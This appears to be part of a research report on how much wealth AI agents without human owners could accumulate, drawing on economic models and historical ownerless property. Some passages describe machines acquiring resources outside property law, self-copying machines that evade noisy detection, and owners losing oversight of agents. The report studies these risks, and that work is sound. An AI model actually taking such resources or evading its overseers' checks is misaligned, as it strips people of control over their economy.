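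The model applies to rules, regardless of whether a person or a program follows them, or why. It therefore suits ownerless agents, which seem to have an advantage in it because nobody withdraws their profits.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β measures the trader's patience, and in the simplest example it equals the fraction of its wealth the trader saves each period. The sum runs over the possible events, where p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are right and grows as they become less accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with a share of zero.

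Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in every period. An ownerless agent knows this, while a human investor thinks the chance is 50%. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the agent's wealth relative to the investor's is multiplied by 1.2 when the event happens and by 0.8 when it doesn't. This compounds to growth of about 2% a period, so the agent's share of their combined wealth approaches 100%. But suppose the agent spends 5% of its wealth each period on inference and the investor spends 2% on living. Each one's index, the log of the fraction saved minus the growth lost to wrong beliefs, is then −0.051 for the agent and −0.040 for the investor. The investor's share now approaches 100%, even if the investor never corrects the 50% estimate.

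The theorem behind the index is in Blume and Easley (2006), *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* It requires strong conditions, including complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Under those conditions, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

If markets are incomplete, a better forecaster can lose wealth share to a worse one. Blume and Easley construct an example in which one trader knows that an asset returns 2 for every 1 invested and another wrongly believes it returns 3. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the informed trader has no way to bet against it. Over ten periods, the informed trader's share of their joint wealth falls from half to under 2%. Blume and Easley acknowledge that the example is contrived, but the problem is real for an agent that has no access to most markets.

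The expectation that the most patient, best-informed investor wins also depends on total resources being bounded. If the economy grows fast enough, a trader whose share of wealth would otherwise shrink to nothing can end up with everything, because traders differ in how willing they are to put off consumption as they get richer. The expectation may therefore not hold if AI causes very rapid growth.

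High average returns aren't enough either. An agent that gains 60% or loses 50% each year with equal probability has an average return of 5%, but its wealth typically shrinks by about 11% a year. The gains of a lucky few could sustain a group of such agents only if the group were infinite. In any finite group, every member's share eventually vanishes, and so does the group's. Blume and Easley make this point in reply to DeLong and colleagues (1991), who argued roughly that a lucky few could sustain overconfident human investors as a group. Newly launched agents could keep a group of agents going, but its wealth would then depend on inflow.

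Having no owner clearly helps an agent survive in one respect. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms pay dividends to their owners. A firm that maximises the expected value of those dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. An agent with no owner can keep all its profits and let its reserve grow without limit.

### Why the advantage could be negative

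An ownerless agent can't invest on the same terms as a person. Its wallet can hold stablecoins, which usually pay no interest, and tokens that anyone can buy. To buy a building or a stake in a private company, it needs someone who will sign a contract with it. An agent with $180,000 in stablecoins that spends $15 a day loses about 3% of its wealth a year. If human wealth grows at 2% a year, the agent's growth advantage is −5 percentage points.

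Access to credit also affects how fast wealth grows. A person with $100 who borrows another $100 at 5% and invests it all at 8% earns $11 a year, while an agent that can't borrow earns $8. The borrower also loses more in a bad year. Lenders want collateral they can seize or a borrower they can sue, and an ownerless agent could offer only collateral. The agent also can't sue people who borrow from it. If 2% of what it lends goes unpaid each year and it has no way to recover the money, it loses 2 percentage points of return, some of which a bank might recover.

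An agent could get around these limits by paying a person to sign contracts and hold assets for it. But that person could keep the assets, and the agent would have trouble proving it owned them, so using a person to reach better investments would also raise the recapture rate.

Skill could outweigh all of this, since an agent that traded much better than anyone else could grow its wealth quickly on public crypto markets alone. But agents with owners can usually rent the same AI model, and if an ownerless agent's advantage came from illegal work, the authorities would have a reason to seize the proceeds.

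### Property that already lacks a beneficiary

Nobody has measured i or c for ownerless agents. But other kinds of property have existed for centuries without a beneficial owner (someone entitled to benefit from it), and their history gives some idea of how large the two rates can get.

The Church in Western Europe is the best example of inflow. Wood, a historian of the early Middle Ages, suggests that it owned very little land in the early fourth century and perhaps a third of all cultivable land by 700, though he calls any such figure a guess. In *Property*, Hicklin, Patzold and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth to two legal principles. People could give a church as much as they liked, whatever their heirs wanted, and a church could give up land only in exchange for something of equal value. In the equation, the law left i unrestricted and held c at zero.

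Going from nothing to a third in 400 years would take an inflow of about 0.1% a year, if losses were negligible and church land was no more productive than other land. Churches probably bought some of the land with their income, so gifts may have been less than 0.1% a year. *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran, 2024) puts private philanthropy in premodern Western Europe at no more than 1% of private wealth. If that means giving per year, the upper limit is ten times the 0.1% inflow.

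Despite the law, some church property returned to people's control. *Secularization of Church Property*, an encyclopedia article, infers from repeated bans on misuse by bishops that such misuse was fairly common. The worst abuse was leasing land to laymen on easy terms, which gave them its use and profit while the Church kept a distant title. An ownerless agent could similarly lose wealth if someone persuaded it to lend money too cheaply. By the eleventh century, churches owned between a fifth of the land in Italy and almost 40% in northern France, according to a study that Hicklin and colleagues cite. The study counted how often charters named a church as the neighbouring landowner. So the share seems to have roughly levelled off after 700. If inflow was still 0.1% a year, a steady share of one third implies that churches lost about 0.2% of their land each year.

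England shows what happens when a government acts on each rate separately. A landholder owed his lord dues, and if he died without heirs the land went back to the lord. Land held by a monastery never went back this way, because a monastery didn't die. Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* gives the text of Edward I's response, which forbade transfers of land into "mortmain" (literally "dead hand"). If a monastery acquired land anyway, the immediate lord could take it within a year. If he didn't, the next lord up had six months, and so on up to the king. Each lord could profit from enforcing the law, so the king didn't need a large staff of inspectors.

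*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) reports that gifts of land to monasteries largely stopped. But the monasteries kept the land they had. More than two centuries later, they, the cathedrals and the parish churches still owned about a third of the land in England and Wales. Cutting i to nearly zero barely changed the share because c was also close to zero.

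Between 1536 and 1540, under Henry VIII, Parliament transferred the monasteries' property to the Crown, which soon sold much of it to pay for a war with France. The usual price was 20 times the land's annual income, and the buyers often included the bailiffs and stewards who had managed the land for the monks. The combined share of Church and Crown fell from 25–35% in 1436 to 5–10% in 1688.

The fall averages about 0.5% a year over those 252 years. That average is misleading, because most of the loss of monastic land happened within a few years. A constant c is a convenient assumption, but for ownerless wealth it may represent a small yearly chance of losing almost everything.

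That chance probably rises with the share. Untaxed wealth grows faster, but as it grows, more people have a reason to confiscate it. *Mortmain in Medieval Boroughs* describes how church holdings reduced the property that a town could tax, which either raised the rate for everyone else or cut the town's revenue. In 1402 the Commons complained that churchmen in the towns wouldn't pay their part.

Waqfs, which are Islamic endowments, held a larger share in some places. A founder permanently dedicated land or buildings to a stated purpose, and an administrator managed them. Estimates of the share of arable land under waqf include a seventh in Iran, a fifth in Egypt, half in Algeria and three quarters in what is now Turkey.

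In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, Kuran (2016) suggests that states let so much property escape their taxes because the waqf was a bargain in which owners got security for their property in return for paying for public goods. If ownerless agents offered similar protection from tax or seizure, people with no interest in AI autonomy might put money in them, and i could become much larger. But most of these people would want something back, and an agent that paid them would count, at most, in the broad share.

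In Egypt, waqf land was still growing by about 20,000 feddans a year in the early 1920s, according to IslamicMarkets' *Waqf Crisis*. (A feddan is slightly more than an acre.) If the country had 5.5 million feddans of farmland, that was almost 0.4% of the total each year.

Governments reversed the growth, as in England. Deguilhem's *Colonial States Claiming Waqf* describes how colonial powers claimed the right to administer waqf property and redirect its income, and in Algeria and Tunisia dismantled the system altogether. A change of administrator could also shift control of a waqf without changing its legal status, as when Egypt's royal administration took over many waqfs from a ministry between 1945 and 1949.

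Modern foundations hold money for purposes instead of owners, but US law generally requires private ones to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year. A foundation that earns 5% therefore doesn't grow, and an ownerless agent with the same investments and no payout requirement would grow 5 percentage points faster, before running costs. Unclaimed bank accounts have a much higher recapture rate, because US states typically take them over after three to five years without contact from the owner. If every forgotten account lasts five years before the state takes it, c is about 20% a year.

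Almost all of this property had human managers, who could defend it in court, collect rents and look for donors. They could also steal from it or surrender it in exchange for a pension, as many monks did. Someone could direct the property, so none of it would pass the control test for an ownerless agent. The historical rates are therefore only a rough guide to what would happen to wealth that no person can direct.

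If nobody has the key to a bitcoin, nobody can control it or benefit from it. Chainalysis estimated in 2017 that between 2.78 and 3.79 million bitcoins, or 17% to 23% of those that existed, were permanently lost (Fortune, 2017). People had lost them in less than nine years, many presumably when coins were worth so little that the keys hardly seemed worth keeping.

These estimates are hard to check because a lost coin looks the same as one whose owner has chosen not to move it. Glassnode, a blockchain data company, warns that no single method can prove a coin is lost. Fidelity Digital Assets (2025) counted nearly 3.4 million long-dormant coins, over 17% of the supply, but noted that about a third belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified creator, and that an unknown number of the rest are lost. Techopedia's *Nearly 18% of Bitcoin Has Been Lost* cites an analyst who found that, in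 the previous 30 days, more than 14,000 coins had reached ten years without moving. That rate, about 0.8% of all bitcoin a year, is an upper limit on new losses because many of those coins still have owners.

Some bitcoin counted as lost is later moved. In April 2024, a wallet that had been inactive for nearly 14 years sent its bitcoin to Coinbase. Fortune (2024) and Chainalysis found that hundreds of thousands of coins that hadn't moved since 2014 had changed wallets in the previous few years. If that means 300,000 out of 3 million over three years, the rate is about 3% a year. Most of these coins were probably never lost, so the figure reflects mistakes in the count as much as recapture. A count of ownerless agents would have the same problem if it included agents whose owners were silent but still had working keys.

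Lost bitcoin is an example of ownerless wealth that sits idle. No one can use the coins to buy chips or fund copies of an agent, and the coins can't earn anything more. They keep their share of all bitcoin, so their growth advantage over other bitcoin in the share equation is about zero.

### The share after 10 and 30 years

These histories give a range for each rate. For inflow, the high case uses the medieval Church's 0.1% of all wealth a year. If the people who die each year have average wealth, a little under 1% of all wealth passes on at death, so the high case would mean that more than a tenth of inherited wealth went to ownerless agents instead of heirs. The middle case assumes they receive about one dollar in every thousand passed on at death, which is a lot for a kind of beneficiary that hardly exists. The low case assumes five ownerless agents a year with $20,000 each, using the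 number that the previous section derived from 10,000 self-funded agents.

The low case uses the 20% recapture rate for unclaimed accounts, the middle case uses the 3% rate for returning bitcoin, and the high case uses the English Church's long-run average of 0.5%. The growth advantage ranges from −5 percentage points, for the agent holding stablecoins, to 10 points, which would require unusual skill. In the middle case it is zero, because the benefit of saving everything exactly offsets poor access to investments.

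All three cases start from zero. The shares are this report's own calculations from the share equation, not published forecasts. The dollar figures assume world wealth of $500 trillion.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth advantage (g) | −5 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Inflow rate (i) | 0.00000002% ($100,000 a year) | 0.001% ($5 billion a year) | 0.1% ($500 billion a year) |
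| Recapture rate (c) | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Share after 10 years | 0.7 billionths | 0.009% | 1.7% |
| Share after 30 years | 0.8 billionths | 0.02% | 15% |

The high case combines three favourable assumptions. Even if all three held, its 15% would probably be too high, because governments would have plenty of time to react. The low case levels off at about $400,000.

Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the other two at their middle values, shows which of them matters most.

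| Assumption | 30-year share at its low-case value | 30-year share at its high-case value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth advantage | 0.011% | 0.10% |
| Inflow rate | 0.0000004% | 2.0% |
| Recapture rate | 0.005% | 0.028% |

Over these ranges, the share depends most on the inflow rate, i. The share is proportional to i while it is small, and nobody knows i to within a factor of a thousand. The growth advantage matters less because 30 years is a short time for an advantage of 10 percentage points or less to compound.

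A much larger growth advantage would matter more than any other factor. With an advantage of 50 percentage points a year, ownerless wealth would end at a 91% share in the middle case. To reach even 1% in 30 years with the middle inflow and recapture rates, it would have to outgrow human wealth by about 20 points every year. That human wealth would include everything people had entrusted to equally capable agents.

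## What models of an economy with many AI systems assume about ownership

The share equation tracks how wealth moves between ownerless agents and everyone else, but it doesn't describe the economy around them. Several economists have modelled economies in which machines do much or all of the work. None of these models forecasts an ownerless share, but they are useful here because each makes an assumption about who owns the machines and the resources the machines use, and that assumption often determines what happens to people.

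### Humans and machines as the same kind of entity

Economists usually treat people as agents and machines as objects. Spending on a person counts as consumption, and spending on a machine counts as investment. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, treats both as entities that absorb resources, supply services such as labour, and change in number:

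N′ = G(x) × N

Here N is the number of entities of one type in this period, N′ is the number in the next, x is the amount of resources each one gets, and G is the growth factor. At some subsistence level of x, G equals 1 and the population holds steady. It grows when x is above that level and shrinks when x is below it. The equation has the same form for people, who need food, and machines, which need electricity and repairs, and it applies whether or not a machine is conscious or wants anything.

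In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) applies the framework to horses. People and horses depended on each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and the number of horses fell. Horses owned no land, so they had no other income when their work lost its value. Korinek worries that most people could end up in the same position.

What each type of entity absorbs depends on the resources it commands, and Korinek lists several ways machines could gain them. Within property law, machines could start with an endowment or accumulate wealth by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside property law, they could use superior intelligence to extract money from people, or take resources by force. He gives the computer virus as an existing example of acquiring resources outside property law, since it uses other people's computers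 without paying. He also mentions "agency rents", the extra income a manager can keep because the owners can't check everything the manager does.

In the share equation, endowments and theft from people are inflow, while productivity and patience affect the growth advantage. Korinek doesn't estimate how large any of these would be, so the machines' share of resources is an input in his framework.

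### An economy without human buyers

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, calls it a fallacy that firms need human customers, a common objection to the idea of a machine economy. A small example with invented numbers, based on the production function in his slides, shows why.

Suppose the economy has 100 units of land, and its yearly output is √(land × workers). A worker can be a person or a machine, and both are equally productive. A person needs 1 unit of output a year to live, but a machine needs only 0.25 for power and repairs. In a competitive market, half of this output goes to landowners as rent and half to workers as wages. Each population grows or shrinks until its income just covers its needs.

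| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | People's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (no machines exist) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| People | 133 | 267 | 200 | 67% |
| Half people, half machines | 93 | 872 | 311 | 30% |
| Machines | 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 0% |

In the last row, firms sell 400 units a year, and people buy none of them. Each machine earns 0.125 in wages and 0.125 in rent, and spends the total on its own upkeep. Demand comes from anyone or anything with income to spend, and in this economy the machines have all the income.

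The objection has some force if "output" means what is left after upkeep. The machines use all 400 units to keep themselves running, so the net product is zero. But gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, includes the replacement of worn-out machines. Measured by GDP, this economy would be four times the size of the one without machines.

The second row shows the best outcome for people, measured by how many the economy can support. Each machine earns 0.25 in wages and needs 0.25 for upkeep, so all its wages go to repairs whether people own it or it owns itself. Human owners would make no profit. Korinek writes that in this outcome either humans own everything or the machines are "emancipated but broke".

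Freeing all 267 machines would raise the ownerless share of machines from zero to 100% but leave output and human consumption unchanged. In this model, land ownership is what matters to people. The ownerless share of capital would barely change, because a machine that earns only its upkeep is worth almost nothing to an owner.

### The return of Malthus

Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population growth would keep most people near subsistence because land was limited. Korinek's version adds machines that need the same land or energy that people need. As machines become more productive, they can pay more for these inputs, while competition from machines lowers human wages.

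In his model, continued growth in machine productivity drives both human wages and the human population towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, and people receive all the rent from scarce inputs.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce inputs that people need.
- Human labour is essential for making something that machines can't do without.

The second condition is hard to meet because people and data centres both need energy and space. The third could hold for a while, for example if only people could repair power stations, but it would stop holding once machines could do the repairs.

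The small example suggests that falling wages alone wouldn't make people disappear. Suppose people keep half the land permanently and each machine becomes twice as productive. The human wage falls from about 0.16 to 0.08, but rents rise so much that the land supports 166 people instead of 93. For people to disappear, they would also have to lose the land, by selling it, borrowing against it or having it taken. Korinek's bleakest result therefore depends on how secure human property is, which the wage calculation doesn't measure. The average figures also don't show what happens to people who own no land, who could not survive on a wage of 0.08.

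Korinek suggests three policies in response. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income, reserve some resources for humans by restricting property rights, or steer technology in a different direction. Reserving resources would keep people from selling the land they depend on, but it would also keep them from putting it to more productive uses.

He also thinks the process may already have begun, and he uses American national accounts to estimate how much machines absorb. In 2018, household consumption was 68% of GDP, investment, which he counts as machine absorption, was 18%, and government spending, which he treats as shared, was 17%. These total more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported. He considers the 18% far too low, since companies record much of their spending on software and data as ordinary expenses.

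But AI systems can absorb resources without owning them. A company's server uses electricity on behalf of the company, so the whole 18% could belong to people and the ownerless share could be zero. According to the Darden School of Business, where Korinek also taught, he regards technology companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest existing examples of artificially intelligent agents. He argues that they accumulate wealth and spend it on their own growth, while their shareholders have limited control. Those shareholders still count as owners in this report.

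Human ownership also does not guarantee that most people do well. Darden School of Business describes two futures that Korinek considered with the economist Joseph Stiglitz: one in which machines separate themselves from humanity, and one in which the richest people use technology to enhance their intelligence and everyone else must compete with them. In the second future, the ownerless share could be zero and ordinary people could still face the same shortage of resources. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, call this prospect a "Malthusian destiny" and discuss how to avoid it.

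### Owners who end up with nothing

In Korinek's framework, people are safest when they own everything, but *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own everything and still consume nothing.

In one model, firms use machines and a fixed supply of electricity to produce output, which can become either consumer goods or new machines. Consumers own the firms and the electricity. People also decide how much power each machine gets, so they can unplug it, but they can't change the software, which determines how the output is divided.

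Each machine's software has a number h. The machine uses its first h units of output to make copies of itself, software included, and turns the rest into consumer goods. Every machine needs replacing after one period, so the efficient value is h = 1. A machine with h = 1.01 makes 1% more copies than it should. If firms treat it like any other machine, its descendants gradually displace the other machines.

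If buyers can read the software, the market can prevent this. Machines with h above 1 sell for less, so firms have little reason to supply them with power, and they die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same amount of electricity, so the machines that copy themselves fastest outnumber the rest.

Ely and Szentes' main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the signal is off by at most 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. A normal machine makes one copy, so its signal is never above 1.1. If buyers see a higher signal, they know the machine made more than one copy, and they can scrap all of its copies.

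| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Growth per generation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 | Grows about 140-fold in 1,000 generations |
| 5% | 12.5% | 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 | Dies out |

The market can detect machines that strongly favor making more machines, but not those that favor it only slightly. More accurate signals don't solve the problem, because a smaller deviation can still go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, machines produce only other machines.

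The proof depends on the largest errors being very rare. If errors were spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine with 1% extra copies. Its growth factor would be 1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96, so it would die out. The theorem also gives no timetable. At half a per cent a generation, people might have centuries to respond if a generation of machines lasted a year, but far less time if software could copy itself every hour.

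Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests two changes to the model, both of which seem reasonable. The first would drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, so that rising costs make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The second would give people a wider choice of contracts with machines, instead of only letting them destroy bad machines. A real company could also audit its machines at random or rebuild them from a trusted copy of the software, which would interrupt the line of descent that the result depends on.

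In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) present the model as a failure of the price system. Economists have proved that, under the right conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome where nobody could gain without someone else losing. The theorem fails here because prices can't reflect the difference between useful machines and mutants. Hadfield and Koh also discuss a milder problem, in which AI shoppers misjudge what their owners want. Those mistakes roughly cancel out if they are independent and equally likely in either direction. If every shopper has the same bias, prices stop reflecting what people want.

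At the end, consumers still own all the firms and electricity, but the prices of machines and electricity have fallen to zero. The property is worthless because no machine will use it to make anything for people. The ownerless share is zero by assumption throughout.

### When compute earns the income

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo asks what happens to wages if computers can do every kind of economically valuable work and the amount of compute keeps growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment may be supplementary. In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

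If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually follows a simple formula:

output = A × (Q + H)

A worker earns the value of the compute that their work saves. People's total pay is therefore A × H, where A is the output from one unit of compute and H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. If Q is the economy's compute, people's share of income is H / (Q + H). With H at 1, that share falls from 50% to 10% to 1% as Q grows from 1 to 9 to 99. Wages don't fall, but their share shrinks because the rest of the economy grows. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, or faster if computers also do scientific research.

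A rough calculation suggests when labour's share might fall to half. The previous estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents, at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, comes to about 3 × 10²² operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, so 8 billion brains come to between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the lower figure in about 8 years and the higher one in about 13. This assumes that a computer needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, which could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. It also assumes someone has worked out how to automate every job.

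Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than Korinek. He argues that workers as a group can't become poorer, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. The argument works if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AI economy for them, and wages could fall. Restrepo acknowledges this, but adds that wages and income from land together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether scarce inputs such as land and energy matter, and whether people keep owning them.

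Restrepo doesn't specify who owns the compute. In his model, whoever owns it receives nearly all the income, and he suggests either redistributing that income through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. If ownerless agents owned 10% of the world's compute, they would eventually receive about 10% of its income. Agents that rented the same 10% would keep almost nothing after paying the rent, because in a competitive market the rent equals the value of what the compute can produce.

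### RAND's two worlds

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates how much more an economy could grow if AI systems could replace people, by comparing two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI helps human workers and researchers but can't work without them. In "Agent World", AI agents can also do the work themselves, and from some year between 2026 and 2030 they can start to multiply faster as compute gets cheaper. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

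Average growth was 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. Agent World grew faster mainly because its number of workers and researchers no longer depends on the human population. The results are most sensitive to how many agents a unit of compute can run, followed by the share of income the economy invests in compute.

According to the report's opening page, the Agent World economy is "nearly four times larger" than Tool World's by 2045. That is hard to reconcile with the growth rates, since (1.058 / 1.02)²⁰ is only about 2.1. In the detailed results, Agent World is 3.55 times the size of Tool World and 3.68 times the size of an economy without further AI. "Nearly four times" fits the second comparison better, but the report applies it to the first.

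The 2.1 and 3.55 figures differ because Sytsma averages the size of the economy across all the runs, and a few runs with explosive growth greatly raise that average. Suppose nine runs have a growth advantage of 2.6 percentage points and one has an advantage of 14.6. The average advantage is 3.8 points, but the average Agent World economy is 2.9 times the size of Tool World, because in the one extreme run it is almost 15 times as large. The median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and about 2.0% for Tool World, better describe a typical run and imply an Agent World economy about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World.

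Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that their work benefits people. He accepts that this assumption would be a problem if most of the returns went to the AI systems themselves. Many runs have millions or billions of agents by 2045, but the model doesn't track who gets their pay. The share going to ownerless agents could be anything from zero to most of the economy without changing the report's growth figures.

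### Minds that own themselves

In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), the machines have a much stronger claim to property. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, imagines that engineers can scan the brains of particular people and run them as software. The resulting minds, or "ems", remember those people's lives and can work, save and own property much as the originals did.

Ems are cheap to copy, so employers make many copies of the most productive ones. Competition between the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Hanson considers both free and owned ems, and he expects the difference to matter less than one might think, because a free em on a subsistence wage also has to work most of the time. Such an em is close to Korinek's "emancipated but broke" machine.

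In Hanson's scenario, ordinary humans can't compete with ems (emulated human brains) for work and have to live off their investments. He thinks the economy might double every month or so, which would make the early distribution of property very important. At that rate, $100,000 invested in the whole economy would grow to about $410 million in a year, and the owner would keep the same share of total wealth only by spending none of it. Someone with $100,000 in an asset that didn't grow would have 1/4,096 of their original share after a year, and someone with no savings would depend on charity or the state.

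Ems also make the definition of an ownerless agent harder to apply. If "human" means a biological person, every free em passes both tests, since nobody else can direct it or take its earnings. But if the law treats ems as people, they count as human owners and the ownerless share is zero. A court ruling on whether ems are people could therefore reclassify most of the economy without changing who holds the wealth.

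### The same output with different owners

| Model | Who owns the machines and scarce inputs | What happens to people | Ownerless share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek, best case for humans | People own all the land, and the machines may own themselves | The economy supports more people than it could without machines | An assumption |
| Korinek, machine-only economy | Machines own everything | No people remain | An assumption (100%) |
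| Ely and Szentes | People own everything | Consumption falls to zero | An assumption (zero) |
| Restrepo | Whoever owns the compute | Wages hold up, but labour's share of income tends to zero | Not specified |
| Sytsma | Not specified, though the benefits go to people | Average income grows much faster | An implicit assumption (zero) |
| Hanson | Free ems own themselves, and humans hold investments | Humans live off capital, and those without any need support | Depends on whether ems count as human |

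None of these models derives the ownerless share from how its economy works. How much an economy can produce this year depends on its workers, machines, land and technology, and the formula for output has no term for who owns them.

Suppose an economy has a GDP of 100, of which capital receives 35 and labour receives 65, as in Sytsma's model. If AI agents do 90% of the work, their labour earns 58.5. GDP is 100 whoever owns the agents and the capital, but people receive all of it only if they own both. They receive 41.5 if the agents keep their own pay, and 6.5 if the agents also own the capital.

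Ownership can affect output over time through saving. Sytsma assigns the whole economy one saving rate in each run, so the 3.55-fold difference in 2045 would be the same whether people or agents received the income. In the land example, output is 200 when people own the land and 400 when machines do, because the machines spend the rent they receive on supporting more machines.

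## Whether the share measures human exclusion

It is tempting to treat the ownerless share as a direct measure of how much control people have lost. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An agent's influence depends on its capability and wealth.
2. An agent with a human principal passes its influence on to that person.
3. An ownerless agent passes its influence on to no one.

If ownerless agents hold 10% of all wealth and are about as capable as other agents, people have lost 10% of the influence. This assumes that influence is always proportional to wealth.

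The informal essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses nearly the same arithmetic. It treats power as flexible influence over the future, of which humanity now has 100%, and equates existential risk from AI with the possibility that AI systems end up with roughly all of it. But the essay divides power between people and AI systems regardless of who owns the systems.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues pay more attention to ownership in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and propose tracking both AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend unsupervised. Both figures would include agents that have owners, because Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning an agent is enough to control it.

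### Influence without wealth

Wealth is only one source of influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people also influence an economy by voting, striking and boycotting, and because other people and institutions need them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI systems took over this work, people could lose much of their influence without losing any wealth, while the ownerless share stayed at zero.

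The share of wealth held by ownerless agents can also overstate how much influence people have lost. If these agents held 40% of the wealth but only people could vote, voters could tax the agents heavily, so people might have lost much less than 40% of the influence.

Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that voting would remain effective. They compare a government that lived off taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives off oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Paying everyone an income from the AI taxes would protect people's spending, but it would also make them rely on a government that no longer depended on them.

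Owning wealth doesn't guarantee influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Owners who can't direct their agents

The premise that an agent passes its influence on to its owner can gradually become false, even if ownership doesn't change.

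Suppose a company makes 1,000 purchasing decisions a day and its managers check 100 of them. It then adopts AI agents and makes 100,000 decisions a day. The managers still check 100, which is now 0.1% of the decisions instead of 10%. A rival that waited for a person to approve each purchase would be slower and lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that when firms expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people to do it. After some years, the managers might not know what to tell the agents even if they had time to intervene.

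This company passes both tests of ownership because it can switch its agents off and keep what they earn. But if it has no one left who can do the work, switching the agents off means closing the business.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs. In both, the share of AI capability and wealth held by agents without human principals could be close to zero.

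Shareholders left decisions to managers long before AI, and an agent that does what its owner wants gives that owner more influence. Owners risk losing control when they can't tell whether the agent is still doing what they want, or can't correct it. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every agent followed its instructions, because firms are limited to instructions that keep them competitive.

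*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. But people who are losing their incomes could vote for restrictions or go on strike while the economy still needs them, which could slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that countries that restrict AI risk falling behind those that don't, and that AI policing could eventually make protest ineffective. If so, resistance would have the best chance of working before the loss of influence is obvious.

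### When a few people own the agents

Even if every agent obeys its owner, most people may have little influence. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways access to agents can be unequal. Some people may have no agent, some may have worse agents, and some may have far fewer.

These differences multiply, so a company with 10,000 agents that each do three times as much useful work as a basic one can do 30,000 times as much as a person with a single basic agent. The gap also matters when agents deal with each other. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently got better deals by exploiting a weaker consumer agent. Even if everyone had identical agents, people who give better instructions would get more out of them.

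The same technology could narrow the gap between people. Sharp and colleagues suggest that cheap agents could compare prices, find benefits their users are entitled to and fill in the forms. For many tasks, a slightly better agent may add little, so a cheap one could be good enough. Start-ups could also do work that once required a large staff. Sharp and colleagues don't predict whether agents will narrow or widen the gap, but expect the answer to depend partly on who controls the services that agents need, such as cloud computing and payments.

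The ownerless share doesn't measure how widely ownership is spread among people. It is zero whether everyone has a capable agent or ten people own every agent and everything the agents manage. Almost everyone would be better off in an economy with widespread ownership and an ownerless share of 5% than in the one with ten owners.

### Half of a larger economy

The ownerless share can also overstate human exclusion. An ownerless agent may take orders from no one, but its customers presumably value what they buy more than the money they pay for it. The agent can also pay taxes and add to total output.

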